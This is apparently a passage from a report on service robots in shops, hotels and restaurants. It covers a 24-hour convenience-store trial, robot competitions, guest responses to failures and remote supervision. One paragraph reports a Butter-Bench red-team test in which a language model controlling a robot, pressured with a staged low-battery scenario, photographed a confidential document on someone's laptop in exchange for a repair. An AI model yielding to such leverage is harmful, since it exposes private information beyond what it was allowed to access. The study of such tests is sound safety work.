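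The robots completed 1,730 tasks by the company's own count, according to *机器人便利店24小时营业，在真实场景中学习成长* (孙 and 游, 2026). *智元6台精灵G2便利店在岗4.5小时 累计完成337项任务* (东方财富网, 2026) gives an interim count of 337 tasks at 2:30 p.m. on the first day, so the first hours can be compared with the rest.

| Task | Total in 24 hours | Per hour, first 4.5 hours | Per hour, remaining 19.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting or serving customers | 683 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
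| Fetching and delivering items | 369 | 18.7 | 14.6 |
| Checking and restocking shelves | 277 | 6.0 | 12.8 |
| Making coffee | 147 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Clearing tables | 128 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Hot food and breakfasts | 126 | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| All tasks | 1,730 | 74.9 | 71.4 |

The total works out at about 12 tasks per robot per hour, or one every five minutes. Łysoń (2026), in *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu*, makes the same calculation but warns against using it to measure productivity, since nobody outside the company knows how long each robot worked or how hard its tasks were. Greetings make up 39.5% of the total and are much easier than picking things up. If the greeter handled all the greetings, the other five robots averaged just under nine tasks an hour each.

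Greetings became more frequent after the first afternoon, even though the later period includes a whole night, which would almost certainly have made them rarer in an ordinary shop. The livestream probably drew people in, and 新智元 mentions visitors who came to pose for photographs. The greeter may also have counted people who only walked past the door. In either case, the crowd was not typical of a convenience store.

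#### What went wrong

In *第一批打工的人形机器人，有的已经失业了* (2026), 潘哥 lists three mistakes the cleaning robot made. The robot mistook the grain of a wooden table for a coffee stain and wiped it repeatedly. When it found a full bin, it left the shop to look for another. It also classed a customer's food as rubbish. 潘哥 writes that it nearly threw the food away, while 新智元 reports that it did.

One robot left the store during the night shift to look for another bin, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026). A human cleaner might do the same, but an unattended robot on a city street at night can get lost, stolen or run over. A rule against crossing the doorway would have kept the robot inside, and an alert to a supervisor would have got the bin emptied.

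The shelf patroller had the opposite problem, waiting for an instruction when it found a gap on a shelf instead of filling it. TechSpot adds that it could not keep up with the shop's sales. This kind of failure is easy to miss in a demonstration, because the robot breaks nothing and does each task correctly once asked.

The four robots that passed also made mistakes. The one at the hot-food counter tore the skin of a steamed bun and dropped a corn cob on the floor. During a busy mealtime, the coffee robot's orders did not update in the system after it made the drinks. 东方财富网's *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026) reports that a robot also dropped a piece of cake because it gripped with the wrong force, then adjusted its gripper and tried again.

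Agibot arranged some of the difficulties itself, having invited presenters mix ordinary and sugar-free cola, shuffle the chewing gum and stand in the aisles with boxes. The robots found the right cola, put the gum back and drove around the obstacles, according to 紫牛新闻's report from the first day. These tests are a reasonable check of perception and navigation, but Agibot knew roughly what the presenters would try. The full bin and the wood grain were more informative because nobody had planned them.

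紫牛新闻 also credited the robots with noticing empty shelf space without a reminder and with telling a table's pattern from a spill. By the end of the shift, the patrol robot had failed for lack of initiative and the cleaning robot had polished the wood grain as if it were a spill. The newspaper may well have seen both abilities work. A robot can do a task correctly at noon and fail at it later, when the light or the table is different, which is a good reason to prefer a 24-hour trial to a ten-minute one.

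#### How much people helped

Agibot has not published how often people helped the robots. TechSpot says it is also unclear whether individual machines stopped for charging or maintenance. Ren Guanghui, a vice-president of Agibot's research centre, told the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online that the team plans to add automatic battery swapping. The robots therefore presumably paused to charge during this shift or had someone change their batteries.

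Technical experts on site as "mentors" told 新智元 that they had found the fetching robot idling and had given it a timed patrol. Engineers could therefore have been watching the video from elsewhere during the night without a shop manager.

Agibot claims that the robots improved on the job with no human in the loop. According to IT之家, the software finds the cause of a failure, changes its approach and stores the lesson without human demonstrations or manual adjustment. This claim is about how the robots learn, so it doesn't establish who picked up the corn.

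Agibot also gave no success rate for the shop, because it published the number of tasks completed but not the number attempted. It did give one for a factory in Nanchang, where G2 robots took tablet computers off a line and put them into testing machines. In six days they carried out 17,625 operations with 99.99% success, according to 紫牛新闻's *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (2026), which means about two failures. 潘哥 gives 64,828 operations and 99.97%, or about 19 failures, perhaps because that count covers more of the line. By either count, the same model of robot failed less than once in 3,000 operations.

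The shop robots' mistakes are therefore hard to blame on poor motors or grippers alone. Ren attributes them to the shop being a more open setting than a factory, with more kinds of products, customers who want different things, and several tools to handle. A hotel room or restaurant table is more like the shop than the tablet line.

Two other shop projects were abandoned. 东方财富网 describes a well-known convenience chain that tried using a robot as its night salesperson. In summer, the glass bottles from the fridge were wet with condensation, and the robot kept dropping and breaking them. It also could not reliably pick up goods in complicated packaging, and the chain gave up. Łysoń reports that another Chinese chain, Hongqi, ended work on a robotic sales system in July 2026 because further investment made no economic sense.

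### The World Humanoid Robot Games

Beijing hosted the second World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026. The event had 666 teams and 2,056 robots, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026). Besides races and other sports, the games included 21 workplace contests, with one for hotels and one for restaurants.

#### Luggage, slippers and beds

The hotel contest took place on 16 and 17 August in a real hotel, Beijing's 五洲大酒店, and 新京报 counted more than ten teams. Each robot had 30 minutes for three jobs:

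- **Luggage:** load two suitcases and two bags onto a trolley, push it to a given room, put the luggage in the right place and bring the trolley back.
- **Restocking:** take a towel, two bottles of water and two pairs of slippers from a cleaning cart, hang the towel flat on its rail, and put the rest in set places.
- **Tidying:** smooth the bed, then collect two dirty towels and a piece of rubbish and sort them into the right bins on the cart.

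Judges marked the robots down for untidy work, so finishing on time did not guarantee a high score. Teams could teleoperate their robots, but a teleoperated run counted only half as much as an autonomous one.

Li Ziye, who ran the contest, told 新京报 that it was hard because a working hotel is cluttered and changeable, and towels and bedding lie differently each time. Li added that a loaded trolley upsets the robot's balance and that errors can compound over the long chain of steps. Zhang Yizhuo, a competitor, thought the building was the biggest obstacle because the robot had to manoeuvre luggage in and out of narrow corridors. Zhang said that a real site differs a lot from one built for practice.

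新京报 did not report scores for the hotel contest or how many teams ran their robots without an operator, so the contest is better evidence of what a hotel wants from a humanoid than of what humanoids can do.

Most teams in the other workplace contests chose teleoperation, according to 北青网's *全自主参赛拿下三项金牌* (2026), a promotional article about the robot maker Galbot. A student competitor said in Beijing Daily's *“硅基帮手”迈出走向生活的第一步* (2026) that more teams ran their robots autonomously than the year before.

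The scoring rule halves the points a team earns with an operator. A team that expects 90 points with an operator should therefore let the robot work alone if it expects more than 45 points that way. If most teams still used an operator, they probably expected their software to earn less than half of what a person could, or had no suitable software.

#### The food counter

The restaurant contest has better-documented results. A robot had 20 minutes to pick up two snacks with tongs after a spoken order, heat them in a microwave and fill a cup with at least 200 ml of drink. According to a referee interviewed by Beijing Daily in *机器人配餐员现场闯三关* (2026), several teams got no further than picking up the tongs, and few completed all three jobs. The small button on the drinks machine was another obstacle.

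A team from Galbot won with a robot that worked alone and finished in 6 minutes 55 seconds without a mistake, according to 北青网. Galbot's robots also won the household contest and took all three medals in the supermarket contest. To guard against cheating, the organizers made teams repeat their skills afterwards, allowing up to five attempts. Galbot's household robot passed on its first attempt. Although the report's tone is promotional, these results are good evidence that the best autonomous robots can now do a counter job that most teams could not finish.

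However, nearly seven minutes for two snacks and a drink is slow for a lunch counter. The snacks were also models of food, according to Beijing Daily. A plastic bun doesn't tear, so the contest didn't test for the problem that the G2 had with a real bun in Shanghai.

Gong Xiao, a member of the organizing committee, told the same newspaper that autonomous robots had done better than many people expected, but that a slight change in an object's material, softness or angle could still lead them to a wrong decision. Such changes are common in hotels, where guests leave towels wet, folded, knotted or under the bed.

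Teleoperation does not guarantee success either. One of the restaurant teams used it and still did not finish, which suggests that the hand, the camera view or the controls were at fault. But a teleoperated G2 won gold in the firefighting contest. 紫牛新闻 reports that an extinguisher weighing up to 5 kg was too heavy for most humanoids' grippers, so the team fitted the robot's wrist with a part that could hook it. The operator then lifted it using a virtual-reality system. The same model won the library contest autonomously, so readers cannot tell from a medal alone whether a person was controlling the robot.

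### Butter-Bench: language models in charge of an office robot

Many current robots use a language model to plan the job and talk to people, and a separate control model to turn each step into movements. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at Andon Labs tested only the language model. They used a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner but no arms, so that poor gripping could not affect the results.

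Each language model received pictures and a map, and chose from commands such as "drive", "rotate", "take a photo" and "send a message". The job was to bring somebody butter. The researchers split it into five smaller tasks, added the complete job as a sixth, and ran each task five times with each of six models. Three people then did the same tasks by controlling the robot through a web page. They had the same commands as the models and did not know the tasks or the layout of the building in advance.

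| Task | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages near the exit | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stages of at most 4 metres | 20% | 100% |
| Complete the whole job within 15 minutes | 27% | 100% |

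The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its runs, while people completed 95%. A version of Gemini with extra training for robots completed 27%. These models are more than a year old and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are weak evidence of what a robot bought today could do, but the kinds of mistake the models made are still useful to study.

The models did worst on the two tasks that required them to take account of the user's situation. None of them noticed that the user had left the place marked on the map. When a user had to collect the butter, most models left too early. Grok 4 sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing the delivery. A hotel robot that did this at a bedroom door would leave with the guest's delivery still on board.

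Models also planned routes poorly, often picking points in a straight line towards the goal with walls in between. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% on this task, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed that to luck, because the robot had drifted around a corner during repeated failed attempts. The robot also drove off the edge of some stairs after the model moved it closer to photograph them for a warning to people.

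In another run, Claude got lost while turning to look at the packages. It already suspected the right bag but wanted a better view, and it went back to its base without answering. The benchmark counts this as a failure, though Sharrock and colleagues point out that no answer is often better than an overconfident one. A robot with a supervisor could have sent that person its photograph and its guess. A test that scores only unaided success penalizes such caution, so it may rank robots in the wrong order for a hotel with supervisors.

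The researchers also tried to get the robot to misbehave. They told the model that its battery was low and its charger broken, then offered a repair in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on somebody's laptop. Claude sent a picture, possibly without recognizing that the document was confidential. Hotels would have to worry about simpler attempts, such as a guest asking a delivery robot what it can see in the room next door.

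The experiment was small, with only five runs per task, so one lucky run could raise a score by 20 percentage points. The 67% for people is two successes out of three. All the runs took place in one environment with fixed lighting and obstacles. The robot had no hands, so it did not face the problems most teams had at the food counter, and a high score would not show that a robot could serve a meal.

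### Which failures a supervisor can fix from a distance

The mistakes in these trials fall into five groups, though some belong in more than one. The last column applies when the supervisor has a working video link and can steer the robot.

| Kind of failure | Examples | What a remote supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Wood grain taken for a stain; stairs not recognized | Correct it from the camera picture, often in seconds |
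| Soft, wet or fragile objects | Torn bun, dropped cake, smashed bottles | Steer a second attempt; somebody on site must clean up |
| Navigation | Narrow hotel corridor, routes through walls, robots in each other's way | Choose another route or drive the robot out |
| Long sequences | Orders not updated, full bin | Correct the record, skip the step or send a colleague |
| Social judgement | Leaving before the user has the butter, treating a customer's food as rubbish | Speak to the customer, if the robot has not acted yet |

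News reports do not show which group of failures is the largest, because journalists pick the funniest mistakes. They are more likely to cover a robot that wanders into the street than ten orders with the wrong status.

Navigation failures are probably the easiest to fix remotely. In Butter-Bench, people using only the robot's own pictures, map and commands completed every navigation task in a building they did not know. This suggests that the robot's equipment was good enough and the planning was at fault, and a remote person helps most with planning. The people were slower than the models because the commands were designed for software, so a supervisor with many robots would need better controls. A remote supervisor also cannot drive a robot back up stairs it has fallen down.

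Perception errors need even less of the supervisor's time. A supervisor who sees the table on a screen can tell the cleaning robot that the brown lines are wood, and the robot can carry on alone. Errors in a long sequence also take little time to fix if the software records its steps. A supervisor who can see that the coffee is ready but the order is still open can close the order with a click. Without a record, the supervisor has to work out what the robot has already done, which may take longer than making another coffee.

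Remote supervisors can help least when a robot has trouble handling an object. They can take over its decisions, but they still have to use its gripper, which will slip on a wet bottle for them too. The robot can try again with some objects, but a torn bun has to be thrown away, and someone on site has to sweep up broken glass before a customer steps on it. An employer who wants robots to handle food and drink should therefore keep a person in the building or give the robots only cans and sealed packets. The shelf-stocking robots that workers in Manila supervise handle goods of this kind.

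A supervisor can easily understand a robot's social mistakes, but often too late to repair them. The supervisor can ask a customer whether a half-eaten sandwich is rubbish, but cannot make it edible again once the robot has thrown it away. People working through a screen also make social mistakes; one of the three in Butter-Bench failed the waiting task.

This remote help depends on somebody noticing the problem, and robots detect some failures much better than others. The robot that dropped the cake in Shanghai evidently detected the drop, because it changed its grip and tried again. The cleaning robot couldn't detect its mistake because it checked the table with the same vision that had mistaken the grain for coffee, so it kept wiping.

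A separate monitor that detects lack of progress, like the Sentinel system described earlier, might have flagged the endless wiping. It would probably not have flagged the robot for throwing away the customer's food, because a robot that leaves a clean table appears to have finished the job. A fixed rule is safer than detection for mistakes of that kind. The robot could ask the customer, or send the supervisor a picture, before it throws away anything edible.

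## Experiments with guests and supervisors: what happens at the handover

A supervisor who knows how to fix a robot's mistake may still fail to satisfy the guest, who may be angry by then. The supervisor may also misread a case after joining it halfway through. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately. Many experiments with guests ask people to imagine a failure, and many experiments with supervisors use drones or robots that explore tunnels, so applying the results to hotels and restaurants takes some care.

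### Whether a humanlike look makes failures worse

A humanoid receptionist's face can lead hotel guests to expect better manners than the robot has, though the hotel may have bought it hoping that guests would like the face. Huang and Lo (2025), in *Human vs. robot service provider agents in service failures*, tested this with 396 adults, mainly in China, who had stayed in a hotel in the previous two years. Each person read one of six stories about a check-in, illustrated with a picture of a woman, a humanoid robot or a machine-like robot.

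In half of the stories, the guest waited in a long queue and then met an indifferent receptionist who used the wrong form of address, such as "Mr" for a woman. Huang and Lo call this a process failure. In the other half, the hotel did not have the type of room the guest had booked, which they call an outcome failure. The table gives the average ratings for process failures, on a scale from 1 to 7.

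| Receptionist | Forgiveness | Expected effort to put things right | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 5.62 | 5.27 |
| Humanoid robot | 3.74 | 5.52 | 5.02 |
| Machine-like robot | 4.07 | 5.03 | 4.36 |

People were most dissatisfied with the human receptionist and least dissatisfied with the machine-like robot. The effect is modest, since the type of receptionist accounted for about 5% of the variation in dissatisfaction not explained by other factors. Huang and Lo report a significant difference in dissatisfaction only between the human and the machine-like robot, so there is weaker evidence that a humanoid robot annoys guests more than a machine-like one. People did expect the humanoid to make significantly more effort to put things right than the machine-like robot.

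After an outcome failure, the kind of receptionist made no significant difference to any of the three ratings. This is plausible, because a family that booked two beds and gets one will care more about the missing bed than about the receptionist. A hotel therefore can't expect guests to forgive overbooking more easily if the receptionist is a cabinet-shaped robot.

In *Robots at work*, Ilies and colleagues (2021) found nearly the opposite at the world's first robot-staffed hotel, presumably the Henn na Hotel in Nagasaki prefecture. Guests who thought the robots could feel were more satisfied, and a failure lowered their satisfaction less. Thinking that the robots could plan and act had no such effect. A laboratory experiment with a service robot gave the same results.

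Both findings could be right, because looking human is different from seeming to have feelings. The hotel guests also formed their own opinions of the robots, whereas Huang and Lo chose which picture each person saw. Fondness for a robot may lead a guest both to credit it with feelings and to forgive it. The laboratory result suggests that fondness isn't the whole explanation, but people who book a robot hotel are probably more forgiving than most.

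How harshly people judge a robot's failure may also depend on the stakes. In *From cafés to clinics*, people judged humanlike robots more harshly for failing in healthcare than in food service, but judged machine-like robots about the same in both. The effect appeared only among people with a low or medium tendency to see human qualities in things. The study recommends less humanlike designs where failures are serious. By that reasoning, it is safer to have a humanoid tell stories in the lobby than handle lost passports, but the experiment did not involve hotel guests.

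### Apologies, and who should make them

When a robot makes a mistake, an employee's apology generally works better than the robot's own. In *How Sincere is an Apology?*, Hu, Min and Su (2021) compared apologies from an employee, a robot using voice and a robot using text. People found the employee more sincere and were more satisfied as a result, especially if they generally liked dealing with humans.

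A robot may make amends nearly as well as an employee if it has something to offer. *The New Frontline*, an article from the University of Central Florida, describes an experiment in which 311 people recruited online read about a restaurant robot called Pepbot that brought the wrong meal. Six versions of the story varied who apologized (the robot, an employee or both) and whether the apology was social or economic in tone. The robot could take the lead effectively, particularly with an economic apology, while an employee's involvement helped more with a social one, possibly because people find a robot's regret harder to believe than its offer of compensation.

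But compensation alone may not bring a guest back to the robot. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2018 review, describes an online survey by Lee and colleagues that compared apologizing, compensating the user and giving the user a choice of options. Compensation did the most for satisfaction with the service, but it did less than the other two for people's willingness to use the service again. Only the apology made the robot seem more competent.

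Explanations help most when they give the guest something to do. The same review describes a robot that adapted its message to the cause of the failure. If a hardware defect stopped it from moving, it gave the reason and asked for help. If it behaved unexpectedly, it prompted the user to reset it. All the participants coped without outside help. Few hotels would want guests to reset a robot, but the robot could apply the same principle by saying, "The card slot is jammed, so please press this button for a colleague."

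In an experiment by Choi and colleagues (2021), summarized by Huang and Lo, humanoid robots could repair a failure on their own with a sincere apology and explanation, but non-humanoid robots could not. Human involvement reduced the dissatisfaction that remained after a non-humanoid robot's attempt. For restaurants that use tray robots on wheels, this supports sending a waiter when a robot fails.

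Another option is to have a second robot join in the apology. *Two is better than one* showed web users videos of about 27 seconds in which a robot drops an ice cream cone, apologizes and offers a free replacement. The paper reports that people preferred apologies from two robots, though this finding is of limited use to a café with only one.

These experiments compare who speaks and what they say, but the timing of the repair may matter at least as much. In the Alibaba field experiment described earlier, employees were much less able to restore the quality of a chat once the customer had become upset.

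Robot failures also affect the employees who apologize for them. *Paying for robotic errors* examines how these failures put stress on hotel staff and change how they manage their emotions. Staff who try to feel real concern for the guest become more engaged in fixing the problem, while those who only act concerned tend to become detached and less engaged. A hotel that measures only guest satisfaction will therefore miss how a robot's mistakes affect staff who didn't cause them.

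### A field trial with human help

The best field evidence on what a human operator adds comes from a 13-day experiment in November 2021 at Nifrel, an aquarium in Osaka (Sakai, Kawata and colleagues, 2024, *Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations*). At each of two booths near the exit, two small robots asked visitors about their favourite animals and then recommended a souvenir. In one condition, a single operator covered both booths and gave the recommendation through one of the robots. In the other, the robots gave it themselves.

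The researchers analysed questionnaires from 391 visitors. Those who got the operator's recommendation were keener to buy the souvenir and more willing to recommend the robots to a friend. By the published figures, the second effect was small, about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings of satisfaction and of how well the robots understood the visitor did not differ significantly between the groups. Sakai and colleagues suggest that people enjoyed talking to a robot and getting a souvenir photograph whoever made the recommendation.

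The comparison has a flaw that may bias the results in the operators' favor. A conversation switched to the autonomous condition if the operator had difficulty managing it, so some awkward conversations may have counted against the robots. The trial also tested human help with a sales pitch, which is easier than calming a guest whose room is no longer available.

### Whether imagined service matches real service

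Most of this evidence on failures comes from people who did not experience one. Huang and Lo's experiment and the Pepbot experiment used written scenarios, and the dropped-cone study and the survey by Lee and colleagues also reached people online. Of the studies of failure, only *Robots at work* clearly includes guests in a working hotel. The dropped-cone study used videos because such an accident is hard to stage in a real restaurant, and few managers would agree to involve their customers.

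Asking people to imagine being served can give misleading results even when nothing goes wrong with the service. In *Imagination vs. Reality*, Wzietek, Siebert and Roesler (2024) asked 63 people at a Swedish university to imagine a robot serving them ice cream, and questioned 65 customers whom such a robot had just served. Of those who imagined the service, 45 (71%) said they would prefer a human, compared with 29 (45%) of the real customers. The association between setting (imagined or real) and preference was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is fairly small but larger than the effect at the aquarium.

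However, the customers were also about 13 years older on average, had chosen to visit a robot café, and had just got their ice cream, so none of them was judging a failure. The groups agreed on the robot's appearance, with 46 people in each choosing an industrial arm over two more humanlike designs. Asking people to imagine a robot may therefore be a better way to learn which design they want than whether they want a robot at all.

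Schmidt, Koerten and colleagues (2025), in *Human Versus Robot*, studied real service in a hotel on a Dutch university campus. They surveyed 200 guests. About half had asked a receptionist for information, and the others had asked a wheeled robot with a tablet. Overall satisfaction was similar, at 5.2 out of 7 for the receptionist and 5.0 for the robot. They conclude that robots can take over routine information without lowering satisfaction.

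Its detailed ratings are less favourable to the robot. Guests rated the robot further from their ideal interaction (4.3 against 5.1) and less warm (4.2 against 5.1). They had also chosen whom to ask, so people who dislike robots could go to the desk instead. If the robot were a hotel's only receptionist at night, those guests would have to use it, and the average rating would probably fall.

These field studies contain hardly any failures, so they can't confirm or refute the scenario experiments on failure. They do give a reason to doubt that people want a human as often as they say when they imagine an encounter. After a real failure, however, people might well want a human more often than they say in scenario experiments, because a guest whose booking has actually been lost may be tired and have nowhere to sleep.

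Laboratory experiments fall between reading about an unreliable machine and working with one. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), 54 people at the University of Melbourne encountered a robot that failed repeatedly, either in the same way or in three different ways. But only six people experienced each kind of failure repeatedly, so a difference between the kinds would be hard to distinguish from chance.

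### Whether guests notice a distant operator, or mind

Guests often can't tell whether a person is speaking through a robot. In *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?*, Li, Dendo and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people online eight short clips of a Unitree G1 robot with a face on a screen. A person controlled its speech, face and gestures in some clips, and AI software controlled them in the others, using the same face and a cloned voice.

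Viewers rated each clip from −10 (certainly AI) to 10 (certainly human). Li and colleagues had decided to treat any difference under two points as practically equivalent, and the averages for the two kinds of clip differed by only 0.34 points. Viewers took rigid timing and mismatched gestures as signs of AI. However, the clips lasted between 5 and 40 seconds, and viewers could not ask questions of their own, as many guests would to try to tell whether they were dealing with an AI or a human.

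Guests may even be happier when they don't know that a person is controlling the robot. In *Teleoperated Robot Acting Autonomous for Better Customer Satisfaction* (2020), operators served real customers while behaving as if the robot worked alone. Customers who did not realize that a person was in control rated the service higher than those who did. This doesn't prove that the discovery lowered the ratings, because a long pause or a clumsy reply could have both revealed the operator and annoyed the customer.

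Choi and Kim (2025), in *Consumer Perception of Employees with Disabilities Who Use Robots*, studied customers who knew from the start that a person was working through the robot. In three experiments with 487 people, participants rated employees with visible physical disabilities lower when they worked through a telepresence robot than when they were present in person. Two of the experiments used scenarios. In the third, a research assistant helped 85 people, either in the room in an electric wheelchair or on a robot's screen. People perceived the employee on the screen as more machine-like.

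A restaurant server who was present in person and used a robotic arm scored as well as a server without a disability, so the technology itself wasn't the problem. Choi and Kim therefore recommend wearable devices over telepresence, but a wearable arm doesn't help someone who can't leave home. The avatar café in Tokyo shows that customers can also react very positively to remote staff when meeting them is the point of the visit.

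Hiding the operator from guests would be a mistake, even though a manager could read these results as a reason to do it. A guest who believes that only a machine is listening may mention an illness or an affair, and may feel deceived on learning that a person heard it. None of these experiments measured that reaction. A short notice that staff can join the conversation would probably lower the hotel's ratings slightly but prevent much worse complaints.

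### Bainbridge's argument about the supervisor

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the supervisor's problem, is about operators of automated industrial plants and includes some examples from aircraft cockpits.

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets whatever is left, which may be an arbitrary collection of difficult jobs.
2. Physical skills fade without use. A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a rusty one overshoots and has to correct. The rusty operator also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from the last correction.
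3. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The first supervisors of an automated plant can draw on years of running it by hand, but their successors will not have that experience.
4. Good decisions depend on a picture of what the process is doing now. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control in order to build one. Someone who has to act quickly after an alarm works with minimal information.
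5. Constant watching is no solution. Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm has to do the watching, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.
6. The operator takes over when something has already gone wrong. The job then demands more skill than usual from a person who has had less practice.

The paper's last irony is that the most successful systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". Almost three decades later, in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) assessed how well designers had dealt with these problems.

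A handover is less risky in a hotel than in a chemical plant or an aircraft. Bainbridge accepts that a machine should shut itself down where this is easy and cheap, and a reception robot can nearly always stop and call for help. Some of the skill a supervisor needs also comes from ordinary life, so a night clerk who talks to people all day doesn't forget how to be tactful because a robot handles the check-ins.

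How much practice supervisors lose depends on how often the robots call for help. A supervisor with 20 robots that each call once every two hours handles ten cases an hour, which is plenty of practice. Bainbridge makes the same point about plants with frequent alarms. If better software removes nine in ten of those calls, nearly all of them routine, guests with no room will still arrive as often as before. But the supervisor will have spent far less time in the booking system and may forget how to find a bed at a partner hotel. The argument is therefore stronger as robots improve.

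It also applies strongly to new remote supervisors. A recruit who has only supervised robots has seen mostly the exceptions, and may not know what a normal check-in looks like, unlike a receptionist who moves to a supervision centre after years of check-ins.

### Noticing that a robot needs help

Supervisors can watch camera feeds continuously or wait for alerts, and *Attune* (2026), a paper on robot operators' attention, notes that mature deployments do both. The half-hour limit on attention is a reason against continuous watching, but it comes from general vigilance research on displays where very little happens, not from research on robots. A supervisor may find it easier to stay attentive when watching twenty busy robots than when watching one quiet corridor.

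Alerts avoid the boredom but miss some cases. Shiomi, Kanda and colleagues (2011) tested a humanoid that greeted people and gave directions at a train station, with an operator who could take control. The robot correctly called the operator in 84.7% of the situations that required help. The operator was in control 25% of the time, and the system successfully guided 68% of visitors. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, so robots today should need less help. They may still miss some cases where they need it, because a fluent wrong answer is unlikely to trigger an alert.

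Some supervisors would notice such a case sooner than others. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* had experts and novices supervise a simulated tracked robot in an unknown tunnel. Everyone saw the same recorded behaviour until they stepped in, which made their reaction times to identical failures comparable. A hotel chain could test its own supervisors this way with recordings of old check-ins, without inconveniencing guests.

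### Understanding the case after an alert

A supervisor may answer quickly without understanding the case. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which a car asks its driver to take over, reviewed in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a paper about drone control. In one experiment, drivers watching a video got a warning either four or six seconds before the car reached fog. The extra two seconds had no significant effect, apparently because drivers grabbed the controls at once without assessing the situation.

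That was enough in fog, where the correct response was obvious. Other experiments in the review found that people drove better after a longer takeover time. In another study, drivers preferred getting an explanation 30 seconds before the critical moment and the request to take over 15 seconds before it, over getting no early alert or both messages at once. Drivers seem to need time to take in an explanation before they act on it.

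These numbers don't apply directly to a front desk. A robot can wait, while a car keeps moving towards the fog, so the pressure at the desk comes from an impatient guest. But a supervisor often has to take in more than a driver does. At the aquarium, the operator's shortest gap between conversations was nine seconds, and Sakai and colleagues thought it was difficult to understand a conversation's history in that time.

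The display can make this easier or harder. In one condition of *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), operators of a mobile robot had to piece the situation together from a map, a camera feed, the robot's position, radiation readings, its current control mode and a countdown. The other condition added indicators that summarized important features of the scene. A hotel supervisor similarly has to combine information from a booking, a payment record and a guest's face. According to *Attune*, poorly designed interfaces can raise an operator's workload, weaken memory and direct attention to the wrong place.

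### Agreeing with the machine too easily

Remote assistance often means approving something the robot has proposed, such as a match between a passport and a booking. If the last 200 proposals were right, a supervisor can save time by pressing "confirm" without comparing the two. Bainbridge wrote that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. These observations come from industrial plants, but there is little reason to think hotel staff would behave differently.

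In the earlier room-key example, the robot was right 99% of the time and the supervisor 99.9%, so the supervisor caught nine in ten of the robot's mistakes. Each handover saved $9 and cost $3. A supervisor who approves nearly everything and catches only one mistake in four is right 99.25% of the time. Each handover then saves $2.50 but still costs $3, so by the handover rule the hotel would do better to let the robot decide alone.

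The hotel could hide the robot's proposal until the supervisor has chosen a booking. That keeps the two judgements independent but takes longer. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which computer help made performance worse, because operators still made the decision themselves and then also had to check the computer. A hotel should probably hide proposals only when a mistake would be serious, such as giving a guest the key to an occupied room.

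Planting false proposals to keep supervisors alert is also risky. Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate. Testing supervisors on recorded cases in a training session avoids that problem, but they know they are being watched.

A supervisor can compare two telephone numbers in seconds, but some decisions are hard to check. If a program weighs dozens of factors to choose which of 60 late arrivals to move to another hotel, the supervisor can't verify the choice and can judge only whether it looks acceptable. When a person must check the details, Bainbridge advises having the computer decide by a method, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

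### More robots and slower links

In the aquarium trial, even two simultaneous conversations caused problems. When both booths were occupied, an operator who had finished one recommendation managed to start the other in 148 of 194 cases (76%). The rest failed because of technical trouble, such as an unstable network, or because the operator could not start the next recommendation promptly.

The operator wasn't especially busy by the usual measure. In the busiest hour the booths handled 17 conversations, and an average intervention took 81 seconds from request to release. Even if the operator had joined all 17, the work would have taken 23 minutes, or 38% of the hour. But each recommendation had to come at a particular point in the conversation, and visitors would not wait indefinitely. The queue calculation for delivery robots allows calls to wait, so it is too optimistic for conversations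 that carry on without the supervisor.

A slow video link makes teleoperation harder, and extra staff can't fix that. Suppose the picture reaches the supervisor half a second late and commands take another half second to reach the robot. A robot moving at 5 km/h travels about 1.4 metres between the moment a child steps out and the moment it can respond, not counting the supervisor's reaction time. At 1 km/h it travels 28 centimetres. A remote driver with a slow connection should therefore drive very slowly or leave the braking to the robot. A one-second delay matters much less to a supervisor who only has to approve a booking.

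### Which remedies look promising

Early warnings are useful for problems that develop slowly, but not for sudden ones such as a dropped cup. If a guest's first card is refused, a reception robot could notify the supervisor while the guest looks for another. This would give the supervisor time to read the booking before taking over. The drivers similarly preferred an explanation before the request to take over. But early warnings also interrupt supervisors for problems that get solved without them. If half of all guests have a second card that works, half of these warnings will be unnecessary.

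Case summaries address the shortage of time more directly. At the aquarium, the operator's screen showed the conversation so far in a table. The two robots also summarized it aloud to each other before the operator joined. For example, one might tell the other that the visitor liked white tigers and ask it to suggest something suitable. This exchange filled the silence for the visitor, and the operator, who also heard it, could then answer naturally.

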